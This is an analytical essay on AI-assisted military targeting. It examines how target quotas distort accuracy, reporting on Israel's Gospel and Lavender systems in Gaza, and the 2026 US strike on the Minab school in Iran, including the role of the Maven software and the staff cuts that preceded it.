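The classification affects who approves the final attack. For planned strikes, the joint force commander approves the missions in the order, and the U.S. Air Force then normally gives the crew authority to engage, within the rules of engagement and other instructions. If a target was not in the order before take-off, the crew may need clearance from an air controller on the ground or from a command aircraft.

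A poorly examined target in the order can therefore escape scrutiny twice, because the staff may have approved it in a long list and the crew may not need anyone else's permission on the day. If the software had found the same target an hour before the strike, someone might have had to consider it individually. The crew must still check a planned target before attacking, but it has good reason to assume that planners have established what the target is. NATO lets commanders consider the kind of target, the level of risk and the expected civilian harm when they delegate authority to engage. A commander could use that discretion to keep the decision on any target that rests on weak evidence, even a planned one.

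The label also affects how sensors are assigned. Planners can assign a drone to watch a scheduled target before the strike and to record the result. A sensor for a dynamic target usually has to come from another task, and the U.S. Air Force approves this only when the new target has higher priority. Odom warns commanders that they need the same sensors to understand the enemy, to find both deliberate and dynamic targets, and to assess the strikes on both. If a drone watching a planned target is diverted in response to a software alert, commanders may lose their last check on who is inside before the planned strike.

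Planned and unanticipated targets also have different records. A planned target should have an electronic folder of intelligence, operational details and legal information. When a target emerges during the day, the Joint Chiefs of Staff direct staff to enter it in shared software tools while the work continues. An investigator would probably find more documentation on a planned target, though software may have generated much of it.

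The label could be most useful in assessment, but Odom found that divisions do not track damage from deliberate and dynamic strikes separately, so they don't know which process produced their results. He argues that a unit can't improve a process it does not assess. Tracking the two separately would still not show how well the software performs, because its nominations appear in both groups. To learn whether software-nominated targets turn out to be wrong more often, a command would have to record who or what first proposed each target.

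## What happens when the number of targets becomes the measure of success?

When a military judges its staff by how many targets they produce, the staff have a reason to propose weaker targets and to spend less time examining each one. Commanders like the number because they can get it every evening, while the effect on the enemy may take months to show. Militaries wanted to raise the number before they had the software, but automated nomination makes it much easier to do.

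### How a measure fails

The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once a government relies on them for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply Goodhart's law to schools, hospitals and police forces. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known wording in 1997, using "target" to mean a goal: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

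David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant described four versions of the problem in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), and all four can affect target counts. In the regressional version, choosing the highest scores also means choosing cases where errors inflated the score. If software ranks buildings by how likely they are to be headquarters, some reach the top because of a misleading report, so the top-ranked buildings are less likely to be headquarters than their scores suggest.

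In the extremal version, a relationship holds only within the range where people have observed it. A staff that raises its output from 50 well-studied targets a year to 60 may well do the enemy more damage. But a staff that produces 30,000 won't necessarily do 600 times as much damage as it did with 50, because the extra targets will be of a different kind.

The causal version arises when a number is correlated with success but does not cause it. A winning army finds and hits more enemy positions, but ordering a losing army to hit more may not help it win. In the adversarial version, people change their behaviour to improve the number. A unit can record one base as twenty targets, and the enemy can put out cheap decoys for it to bomb.

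### The body count in Vietnam

The Vietnam War had no front line whose movement would show who was winning. General William Westmoreland, the American commander until 1968, aimed to kill enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them. The number of enemy dead, or body count, became one of the main measures of progress, and superiors used it to judge officers.

The reported body counts were sometimes hard to believe. In Operation Speedy Express, from December 1968 to May 1969, the 9th Infantry Division reported killing 10,899 enemy fighters in the Mekong Delta but captured only 748 weapons, about one for every fifteen dead. The Army explained the gap by saying that many guerrillas carried no weapon of their own and that many had died at night or under air attack. Kevin Buckley reported in Newsweek in 1972 that perhaps 5,000 of the dead were civilians. For his book *The War Managers*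 (1977), Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general, surveyed Army generals who had served in Vietnam, and 61 percent said that units had often inflated the count.

An honest body count would also have misled commanders, because North Vietnam kept replacing its losses and fighting. But a body count was at least supposed to record a result. A count of targets struck records only what a force attacked, and a count of targets nominated can include targets that were never attacked.

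### A quota of 5,000

A target count can mislead even when no one is dishonest. Suppose software ranks the buildings in a region by how likely they are to be military sites. Of the 1,000 highest-ranked buildings, 90 percent are military sites, as are 60 percent of the next 4,000. A commander who has been asking for 1,000 targets now asks for 5,000.

| | Quota of 1,000 | Quota of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
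| Correct targets | 900 | 3,300 |
| Wrong targets | 100 | 1,700 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 66% |

The quota has grown fivefold, while the number of correct targets has grown less than fourfold and the number of wrong ones seventeenfold. The new average of 66 percent correct understates the drop in accuracy among the added targets. The original list contained one wrong target for every nine correct ones, whereas the additions contain two for every three.

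Reviewers could remove wrong targets from the longer list, but if the staff hasn't grown, they would have only a fifth as much time per target as before. To bring the list back to 90 percent accuracy without losing any correct targets, they would have to find about 1,333 of the 1,700 wrong ones, or 78 percent.

Accuracy doesn't have to fall this steeply. With better sensors, the next 4,000 candidates might also be 90 percent correct, and the longer list would then hold 500 wrong targets. The damage depends on how fast accuracy declines down the ranking, so a commander setting a quota needs to know the accuracy of the last targets added, which the average for the whole list doesn't show.

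### Israel's supply of targets

The war in Gaza that began in October 2023 is the best-documented case of a military using AI to increase its output of targets. In earlier wars there, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) ran short of targets. *'A mass assassination factory'*, a November 2023 investigation by +972 Magazine, draws on accounts from seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. Intelligence officers told the magazine that striking 100 to 200 targets a day had exhausted everything of military value after ten days in 2021 and three weeks in 2014. The article also gives the totals for each war, which can be used to calculate rough daily averages.

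| Operation | Targets struck | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | About 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

The 2023 bombing of Gaza was faster than earlier campaigns and continued past the point at which they had run out of targets. *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023) reported more than 22,000 targets by mid-December, including over 3,500 in the two weeks after a truce ended.

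The best-known figure for the change comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, in an interview that The Jewish Press (2024) dates to 30 June 2023. Kochavi said the military had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new AI-based targeting directorate had produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. The implied 730-fold increase compares a slow year with the height of a war, when analysts have more to observe and more reason to work quickly. Kochavi was also praising a directorate the military had built under his command.

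Slow target development had apparently limited how long Israel could bomb at full pace. Nobody had designed it as a limit, and ceasefires also ended the earlier wars. Even so, a force that needs weeks to build a case for each new target must eventually slow down or stop.

### The Gospel and Lavender

*Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation, drew on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the Israeli military's AI systems. Two of them said that the target bank, which analysts had built up over years, ran low after October 2023. The military refilled it with the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), software that combines the predictions of hundreds of algorithms. These search intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks and propose the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other sites. An analyst vets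 each proposal, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the bank.

Some of this speed may have come without any loss of quality. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas fighters used to hide their digging. A former officer said that the tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. A person can still look at each photograph that the software picks out.

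The other main system, Lavender, scores people. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) explains how it probably works. The software finds patterns in the data of people the military already suspects of belonging to an armed group, then scores everyone else by how closely they match. Being in a chat group with a suspect or often changing phones could raise a person's score. Officers reportedly choose the score above which someone can become a target. Human Rights Watch could not document when the military used these tools or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

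Lowering that threshold has the same effect as raising the quota in the invented example. For *'Lavender'*, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. A senior officer, identified as B., said that on days when no one scored high enough, "we attacked at a lower threshold". At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people. B. also said that when officers defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began marking police officers and civil defence workers.

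The same sources said that intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. About two weeks into the war, the army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence behind each name. The sample size was reasonable, since a sample of 400, for example, would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. But the result applied only to the threshold and definition in use at the time. Lowering the threshold would add people whom the software had rated as less likely to be affiliated, and no later test at a lower threshold appears to be public.

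### Judged by output

A soldier who worked in the targeting directorate told +972 Magazine that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate" and that there was no time to look deeply into any of them. Abraham, who wrote that article, also said in PBS's *Israel targets infrastructure in Gaza to ramp up civilian pressure on Hamas* that a source was being judged by the quantity of targets rather than their quality. That source may be the same soldier, so the two reports shouldn't count as independent evidence. A few months later, B. gave a similar account, saying that superiors shouted at his unit to bring more targets. No orders or promotion criteria that would confirm this pressure have come to light.

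There is more evidence on how review changed. The Washington Post reported that before the war, analysts had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources and keep the information current. A senior officer and a military lawyer also had to validate the target before it entered the bank. Early in the war, about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. Many vetted proposals from the Gospel and Lavender, and vetting took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. Two people said the military now required one piece of human-derived intelligence, instead of two, to support a Lavender prediction. A soldier said some poorly trained troops attacked people without any corroboration.

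One of Abraham's sources normally spent about 20 seconds on each person, enough to check that the target was male. The Washington Post also heard that at certain times confirming the target was male was the only corroboration required. Both investigations describe such shortcuts, but neither can show how common they were.

A rough calculation shows why a unit under pressure to produce more targets would favour the shorter check. If the 300 soldiers worked in three equal shifts, about 100 would be on duty at any time, for a total of 2,400 working hours a day. Reviewing 37,000 people for five hours each would take them 77 days, even if they did nothing else. At 20 seconds each, they would finish in about two hours. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) suggests that the tools might have been a useful starting point if the military had employed enough analysts to investigate every recommendation.

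The IDF may also have learned little from its strikes. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, by Noah Sylvia of the British defence institute RUSI, cites Abraham's report that the IDF stopped assessing the damage from strikes on junior militants. Sylvia saw no sign that it was feeding the results of strikes back into its models, and without that feedback the models would keep repeating their errors. Sylvia writes that the IDF apparently turned to more dynamic strikes, for which the rules are often looser, as it used up its bank of targets. If so, the demand for targets weakened the checks on both kinds of strike, because staff vetted planned strikes faster and then replaced some of them with hurried ones.

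### What the Israeli military says

In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls it "completely false" that the two systems select targets autonomously or that it uses them to strike unlawfully. It says the Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to look at more closely. The analyst examines the basis for each suggestion and decides whether the object meets the legal definition of a military objective, and an authorised intelligence officer must agree. The IDF describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says that an entry in it is not enough to make someone a target.

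An operational commander then hears from other specialists in a separate process and weighs legal and humanitarian considerations before deciding whether to strike. The IDF says its procedures require an individual assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for every strike and forbid approval by category.

This mostly describes what the rules require, while the soldiers described what they and their colleagues did. Both accounts could be accurate, since an analyst who spends 20 seconds on a suggestion has formally reviewed it. Figures for review times and for the share of suggestions that analysts and lawyers rejected would help settle this, but the IDF does not seem to have released any. Sylvia thinks it unlikely that a military lawyer rigorously examined every strike, though this is an inference from the number of strikes, not from testimony.

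One denial is harder to reconcile with the evidence. In a 2024 statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the IDF said that it used no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether a person was one. But according to Human Rights Watch, the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a presentation in February 2023 on a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". He stressed that people made the final decisions.

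Much of the demand for targets came from policy. Abraham's sources said that before the war the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes, but that it then decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever their rank. Two of them said that it also accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, said in The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules, not because the machines were malfunctioning. It would be hard to blame the software for the army's decisions, but without it the army could hardly have produced the tens of thousands of names needed to carry them out.

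### Lawful on paper

The quota example is mainly about the danger of wrong targets, but the sociologist Ori Schwarz argued in a 2026 article that AI could serve mass killing in Gaza even if it made no errors.

In his account, the Israeli military had adopted a doctrine of "lethalness", which made killing as many enemies as possible an aim in itself and a way to rate units. But it had also built the law of war into its procedures, with lawyers among the people who approve strikes, so it could not simply bomb a neighbourhood and needed a separate reason to strike each building or person. AI could supply those reasons in bulk by linking each one to Hamas through a different piece of data, which officers then wrote up as a case. Thousands of individually justified strikes could together destroy whole districts.

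Some testimony in +972 Magazine fits this argument. In the first five days, Israel struck 2,687 targets, of which 1,329 were "power targets", mainly high-rises and public buildings. A source who had worked on earlier offensives recalled being told to look for high-rises in which half a floor could be linked to Hamas. Another former official said that Hamas was present everywhere in Gaza, so anyone who wanted to turn a high-rise into a target could find a way. The file on such a building might contain nothing false.

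The Israeli air force's chief of staff said that all these strikes had legitimate military targets. A less sinister explanation for the volume is that Hamas had tens of thousands of members and placed its forces among civilians, so even a restrained army would have had a long list. Schwarz relies on public statements and interviews with reserve officers, which are better evidence of how people produced targets than of what the leadership intended. He also says that AI alone does not explain the killing. The number of strikes that lawyers and commanders rejected because of expected civilian harm would be a good test of his thesis, because many rejections would mean that the legal review had substance.

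If Schwarz is right, the number of targets would be a poor measure of success even if targeting were more accurate. One of Abraham's sources called low-ranking militants whose homes the army bombed "garbage targets". The army could identify all of them correctly, and bombing them could still add little to the defeat of Hamas. In the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett make the related argument that AI widens the range of people and things that militaries consider targetable, so it may produce more targets rather than more accurate targeting.

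### Strike tallies in the Iran war

American officials used strike totals as evidence of success during the 2026 war with Iran, in which US forces hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) compared figures released by the American and Israeli militaries and found that about twice as many targets were hit in the first days of the war as in the opening days in Gaza. Such comparisons are approximate, because one military may count a base as a single target and another may count every building on it.

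In late March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that no military in recorded history had been "so quickly and so effectively neutralized", but the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Iran was still striking Israel and the Gulf states after more than a month of bombing. In June, Turse (2026) concluded that the United States had achieved none of its stated goals. Armstrong (2026) pointed out that Iran's missiles had damaged refineries and halted tanker traffic, and compared this combination of tactical success and strategic failure to Vietnam.

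Steven Feldstein, the former State Department official, told O'Connor in November that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He thought they had focused too much on the number of targets struck, at the expense of the wider strategy. Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, although Central Command had nearly used up its target list months earlier. The list evidently covered what the force knew how to hit, but not everything Iran needed to keep fighting.

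Automation is only partly to blame for this. The first day's strikes came from the long-standing target list, and The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* described the role of AI up to then as limited. Bombing might also have failed to achieve the war's political aims however carefully commanders had measured it. Public tallies also don't prove that commanders relied on the same numbers in private. Still, the tempo seems to have affected staffs. Sylvia said in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that commanders faced greater pressure to create targets quickly.

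### Better measures and how to game them

A command that wanted to know whether its targeting was working could track other numbers, but units could manipulate those too.

| Measure | What it could reveal | How a unit could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of struck targets that a later inquiry confirms | Misidentification | Pick easy targets, or grade its own strikes |
| Accuracy of the lowest-ranked targets approved | A quota set too high | Move a few certain targets to the bottom of the list |
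| Share of nominations that reviewers reject | Whether review changes anything | Nominate hopeless candidates for reviewers to reject |
| Time spent on each review | Rushed approvals | Leave folders open on the screen |
| Civilian deaths per strike | Harm to civilians | Avoid investigating, or record the dead as fighters |
| Enemy missile launches per day | Military effect | Report only a favourable week |

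The number of enemy launches is the hardest of these measures for a staff to fake, because the enemy decides when to fire. It is also hard to interpret for the same reason. A week with few launches may mean that the launchers are gone or that their crews are saving missiles.

Using several measures helps, because a trick that improves one often worsens another. A unit that picks only easy targets will have a high confirmation rate but may not reduce the enemy's launches. A unit that nominates hopeless candidates makes its reviewers look strict, but it also makes its own nominations look poor.

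An inquiry after the strikes would probably be the most useful single addition. Larry Lewis, who led the earlier American studies of civilian casualties, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine makes the decision. A command could investigate a random sample of the targets instead of all of them. In the invented example, 400 of the 5,000 targets would be enough to estimate the true accuracy of 66 percent to within about five percentage points. The sample should include enough of the lowest-ranked targets to judge them separately, and the command should draw a new one whenever it changes the threshold.

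It is hard to find out what was at a site before it was struck. Satellite images can show that a building has collapsed but usually not who was inside, and investigators often can't reach the site during a war. If they leave out every unclear case, they will overstate accuracy whenever mistakes are harder to confirm than successes. They would need to report the unclear cases separately, and someone outside the unit that chose the targets would have to decide which cases were clear.

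## What failed in the strike on the school in Minab?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town near the Strait of Hormuz, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The strike was planned, and the missiles apparently hit the building the planners had chosen. The planners believed it belonged to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. But the building had been a school for years, and at least one American analyst had noticed the change by 2019.

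As of 26 November 2026, when O'Connor wrote about the strike, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry. The public account of what happened on the American side therefore comes mostly from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists, and some of those officials may work for organisations that the inquiry blames.

### The morning of the strike

*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the morning using videos, satellite images and interviews, including with people in contact with the families. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. After bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, teachers called parents and asked them to pick up their children. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. One father picked up his ten-year-old son, drove to a supermarket and heard explosions ten minutes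 later. Weapons hit at least five buildings in the compound, and the school collapsed.

The Associated Press could not establish how many weapons hit the school. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit it. His article summarises a Bloomberg investigation into the Pentagon's inquiry. His newsletter is openly hostile to the Trump administration, so his conclusions call for more caution than the details he relays.

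Reported death tolls range from 156 to 168. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reproduces the Minab prosecutor's final count of 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Airwars identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

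Higher figures circulate in the United States. In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 deaths, and a July letter from senators refers to at least 175 (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, by Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, cites Iranian state media for the highest figure, 168 children and 14 teachers. The Associated Press gives 168 as state media's figure for all the dead, so someone may have mistaken the total for the number of children. The lower counts seem more reliable because Airwars matched its count to names. The prosecutor listed 73 boys and 47 girls, although many accounts describe a girls' school.

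### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building was once part of the base next door. According to the Associated Press, Iran fenced it off and converted it into a school more than a decade before the strike. It became one of over 30 schools with the same name for families with ties to the Guard or other state institutions, though local children attended too. Bloomberg's reporting, as Erfan relays it, suggests that the dividing walls and separate entrances were complete by 2017. A commercial satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

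Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, described the site differently in May, when he told a congressman that the school was "located on an active IRGC [Revolutionary Guard] cruise missile base" and that this made the case more complex than most. Al-Monitor (2026) reported the exchange and noted that the school's archived website placed it beside a Guard compound. Even if Cooper is right, his description does not explain the mistake, because the no-strike rules required analysts to record a school on a base separately and normally treat it as civilian.

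The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst noticed the school and flagged the changes in 2019, in a digital intelligence tool with no link to the official target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. A U.S. official similarly told the Associated Press that agencies had not shared the discovery widely enough and that the people developing targets did not know the building was a school.

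The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. An automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB.

An error in this database can make several checks fail at once, because the no-strike list, the estimate of civilian harm and the legal review all rely on it. The error can also survive repeated reviews. If four reviews each had an independent one-in-two chance of catching it, the chance of all four missing it would be one in sixteen. But if all four reviewers relied on the same entry, the last three would add almost nothing, and the error would survive about half the time. Reviews failed in much the same way before the bombing of the Chinese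 embassy in Belgrade.

The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the images were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. If Bloomberg is right, the walls, the pitch and the playground markings were already visible from above by then. Either the staff used older or poorer images than the report suggests, or someone looked at a picture of the school without checking what the building was, which is an easy mistake when the only task is to measure a known building's position. Staff may also have used newer images at other stages, such as the estimate of civilian harm.

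### How a target list ages

Even a list that was entirely correct when analysts compiled it becomes less accurate as buildings change hands. If a fraction *r* of the sites change use each year and nobody corrects the entries, the share that is wrong after *n* years is:

share wrong = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The rate at which sites on a target list change use does not seem to be public. If it were 1 percent a year, about 6.8 percent of the entries would be wrong after seven years, or 68 on a list of 1,000, and about 18 percent would be wrong after 20 years. At 2 percent a year, about 13 percent would be wrong after seven years. Some American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder.

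Most wrong entries would not lead to a disaster like the one in Minab. Bombing a barracks that has become a depot, or a radar site that now stands empty, would only waste a missile. But if one in ten of the changed sites had become something like a school or a clinic, about seven of the 68 wrong entries would be for such places.

Preventing this takes steady work more than speed. If rechecking a site takes two hours, checking 1,000 sites once a year takes 2,000 hours, roughly one full-time analyst's work. With the rechecks spread evenly over the year, the average entry would have been checked six months earlier, and only about 0.5 percent of entries would be wrong at any time. But a real database holds far more than 1,000 entries, and the analysts also need fresh imagery of each site.

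The work is also unrewarding for staff whose superiors judge them by output, because it adds no targets and removes some. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. He still thought a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

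### The warnings before the war

The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that the building was on the American target list before the war. A letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) describes it as being on preselected lists of "verified targets". Former officers told Albergotti that the compound would have counted as a deliberate target. If so, the strike belonged to the category for which doctrine calls for the most checking.

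The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts telling staff to re-verify old intelligence. CNN's sources said senior commanders knew of the warnings and approved the strikes anyway. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, writes that two of the sources attributed this to "expediency" in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and said the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. Common Dreams carried the same claims, but all these articles rely on the same anonymous sources.

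How reckless the decision was depends on what share of the targets carried a warning, which nobody has published. If only a few dozen of the first day's 1,000 targets did, a small team could have rechecked them in a day or two. If most did, rechecking them all at two hours per target would have taken 100 analysts up to 20 working hours each, and commanders may have come to see the warnings as routine. Even then, they could have had the buildings nearest to homes rechecked first.

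The New York Times (2026) observed that staffs sometimes leave information unverified in the opening days of a war, when events move fast. But the United States and Israel started this war and chose the date. They may have had little choice about the timing of some of the first strikes, such as the one that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who might otherwise have moved. A missile base near the Strait of Hormuz would also be an obvious early target, because it could fire if left alone. These reasons apply less strongly to each building inside the compound, and the planners could have left a doubtful one for the second day.

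Checking this building would not have taken long either, because the evidence about the school already existed. The school had a website, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Comparing old and new satellite images would have shown the wall and the separate entrance. Albergotti's experts did not know whether anyone had asked for such a comparison during the final review before the strike.

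It is also unclear whether anyone requested vetting, the optional review by outside intelligence agencies. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Either the agencies vetted the site and failed to connect it with the 2019 note, or planners worked on the strike for years without using the check best suited to catching this error.

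### Was Maven to blame?

In March, soon after critics had begun to blame AI, Albergotti's sources attributed the failure to human error. They said analysts had missed small changes in satellite images and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can process far more material than a human staff.

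Bloomberg's September report on the inquiry, as Erfan relays it, added other causes. Officials said an order for an extensive assault in the last days of February left staff much less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts. Staff used Maven to build and vet target lists in minutes, a task that had once taken hours. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not.

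Both accounts begin with the bad entry, since the inquiry apparently also found flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. They differ over why nobody caught it. Albergotti may be right that suitable software would have found the school, but the software Central Command was already using did not help. A program that reads MIDB will find a naval facility at the site unless someone also gives it the newer images or the 2019 note.

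Bloomberg also reported, according to EconoTimes, that Maven recommended the school site as a target. This could be consistent with a list that analysts had compiled over decades, because Maven may have recommended an entry that was already on it. In that case, the misidentification was an old human error that the software carried into the first day's strikes, perhaps making the target look newly analyzed.

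The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is very probably true, but it does not establish how much that person relied on what the software showed them.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. After the strike, the company added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence, looks for reasons to disqualify a target, and flags errors that human reviewers missed. Erfan treats the addition as a tacit admission. It could equally be an ordinary response to a customer's newly urgent need, and it is consistent with Palantir's claim that the earlier version was never meant to do these checks.

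If Palantir and Bloomberg's sources are both right, staff at Central Command believed that Maven was checking the intelligence, while Palantir believed that the staff were checking it. Such a misunderstanding can arise without any malfunction, and it is more dangerous than having no software, because staff who know they have no automatic check have a reason to check the intelligence themselves.

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2026) holds the institution responsible. She compares Minab with the attack on the hospital in Kunduz and the drone strike in Kabul, neither of which investigators attributed to AI. Larry Lewis, a specialist in civilian casualties, takes a similar view of the cause. He told O'Connor that civilian deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which merely copies existing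 military tasks can speed up such errors. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that would help prevent harm to civilians, and so don't get them.

### Cuts to the civilian-harm staff

The Pentagon had created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence after late 2022 at Congress's direction, and commands had their own specialists in reducing civilian harm. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut both. According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg, the Pentagon removed about 90 percent of these staff, leaving fewer than 20 across the department. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

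Wes Bryant, who joined the centre as a branch chief in 2024, told the Associated Press that the cuts ended its work updating no-strike lists. A former Pentagon official called the bombing a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

The dates weaken that second claim. The analyst's note had gone unseen since 2019, and the new staff had not found the school before Hegseth arrived in 2025. Bryant himself said that while he worked at the Pentagon, it was well known there that the no-strike list was out of date. The cuts did not put the school on the target list, but they halted corrections that were under way.

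The old team at Central Command could not have read every folder at short notice either. At two hours per folder, ten people would have needed 25 eight-hour days to cover the first day's 1,000 targets, and one person would have needed 250. But ten specialists could have picked out the old entries in populated places, and someone whose only job is to look for civilians has more reason to open a map than a busy targeting officer does. The specialists could also have objected when commanders set the warnings aside, though those commanders might have overruled them too.

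### An inquiry without a published report

The military had good early evidence that it was responsible. Cohen reports that within a week the military had finished the first two stages of its damage assessment, which indicated that the United States had hit the school. A general from outside Central Command then led a separate inquiry and submitted findings to the command in April. In June, President Trump said of the strike, "I don't think it was us."

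The third stage of the assessment, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency usually reviews all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike. One of them said that senior leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a third-stage assessment of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted Trump's claims. A U.S. official gave Cohen a different explanation, saying that the inquiry was meant to replace the third stage and that Central Command needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

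In mid-October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to expect no release before the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Crust News. Hegseth said on 20 October that the investigation was continuing and that the results would come out in due course (RIA Novosti, *Хегсет*, 2026). By comparison, after the Kabul strike of 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

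The delay may have done practical as well as political harm. Cohen's sources said that while Central Command was still bombing Iran, it let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from their interviews. If other old entries remained on the list, the people selecting targets from it could not learn from this one.

### Which checks did speed remove?

The table gives the most likely explanation for each check, on the public evidence. An official report could change several of the rows.

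| Check | What apparently happened | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Target development | The entry kept the building's old function | Failed by 2019, through unconnected databases |
| Vetting | Nobody has confirmed that it took place | Unknown |
| No-strike list | No entry stopped the strike | Old database, then a halt to updates |
| Validation and legal review | Reviewers approved a supposed naval facility | False information from the entry |
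| Collateral damage estimation | Analysts had no record of a school to count | False information from the entry |
| Civilian-harm review | No specialist looked at the site | Staff cuts |
| Response to warnings about old data | Commanders approved the targets anyway | Haste, by their own decision |
| Final review before the strike | Nobody noticed the school | Haste, and possibly reliance on Maven |

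Most of the failures therefore began before anyone was in a hurry, and the strike could have passed several of the later checks even if they had worked perfectly. Speed seems to have mattered at the end, when a recheck or a response to the warnings might have caught the earlier errors. Even then, the effect of speed is hard to separate from that of policy, because senior people chose the date, the scale of the first day and the number of staff available to prepare for it. The choice of weapon also removed a chance to catch the mistake, because a Tomahawk has no crew above the target who might have seen parents arriving at the gate.

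Without Maven, the school would almost certainly still have been on the list. It is less certain that the United States would have struck it that morning, because a staff working by hand might have prepared fewer targets and spent longer on each. But the United States might still have hit the base among its first few hundred targets because of its location.

The scale of the first day also left commanders little chance to act on the mistake, however carefully anyone had reviewed a particular folder. Some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, but US forces had struck more than 1,000 targets by the end of the first 24 hours. If they had spread those strikes over several weeks, commanders could have paused after Minab and searched the rest of the list for other old entries, but Iran would also have had several weeks to move its missiles.

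## Is a rapid approval still a lawful decision?

A rapid approval can be lawful, because the law of war sets no minimum time for reviewing a target. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take every feasible step to check what they are attacking. Half a minute may be enough for the final approval if colleagues have already done the checking, but it will rarely be enough if the target gets no other examination. It is harder to say whether lack of time excuses an attacker who chose the fast pace.

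### An attacker's duties

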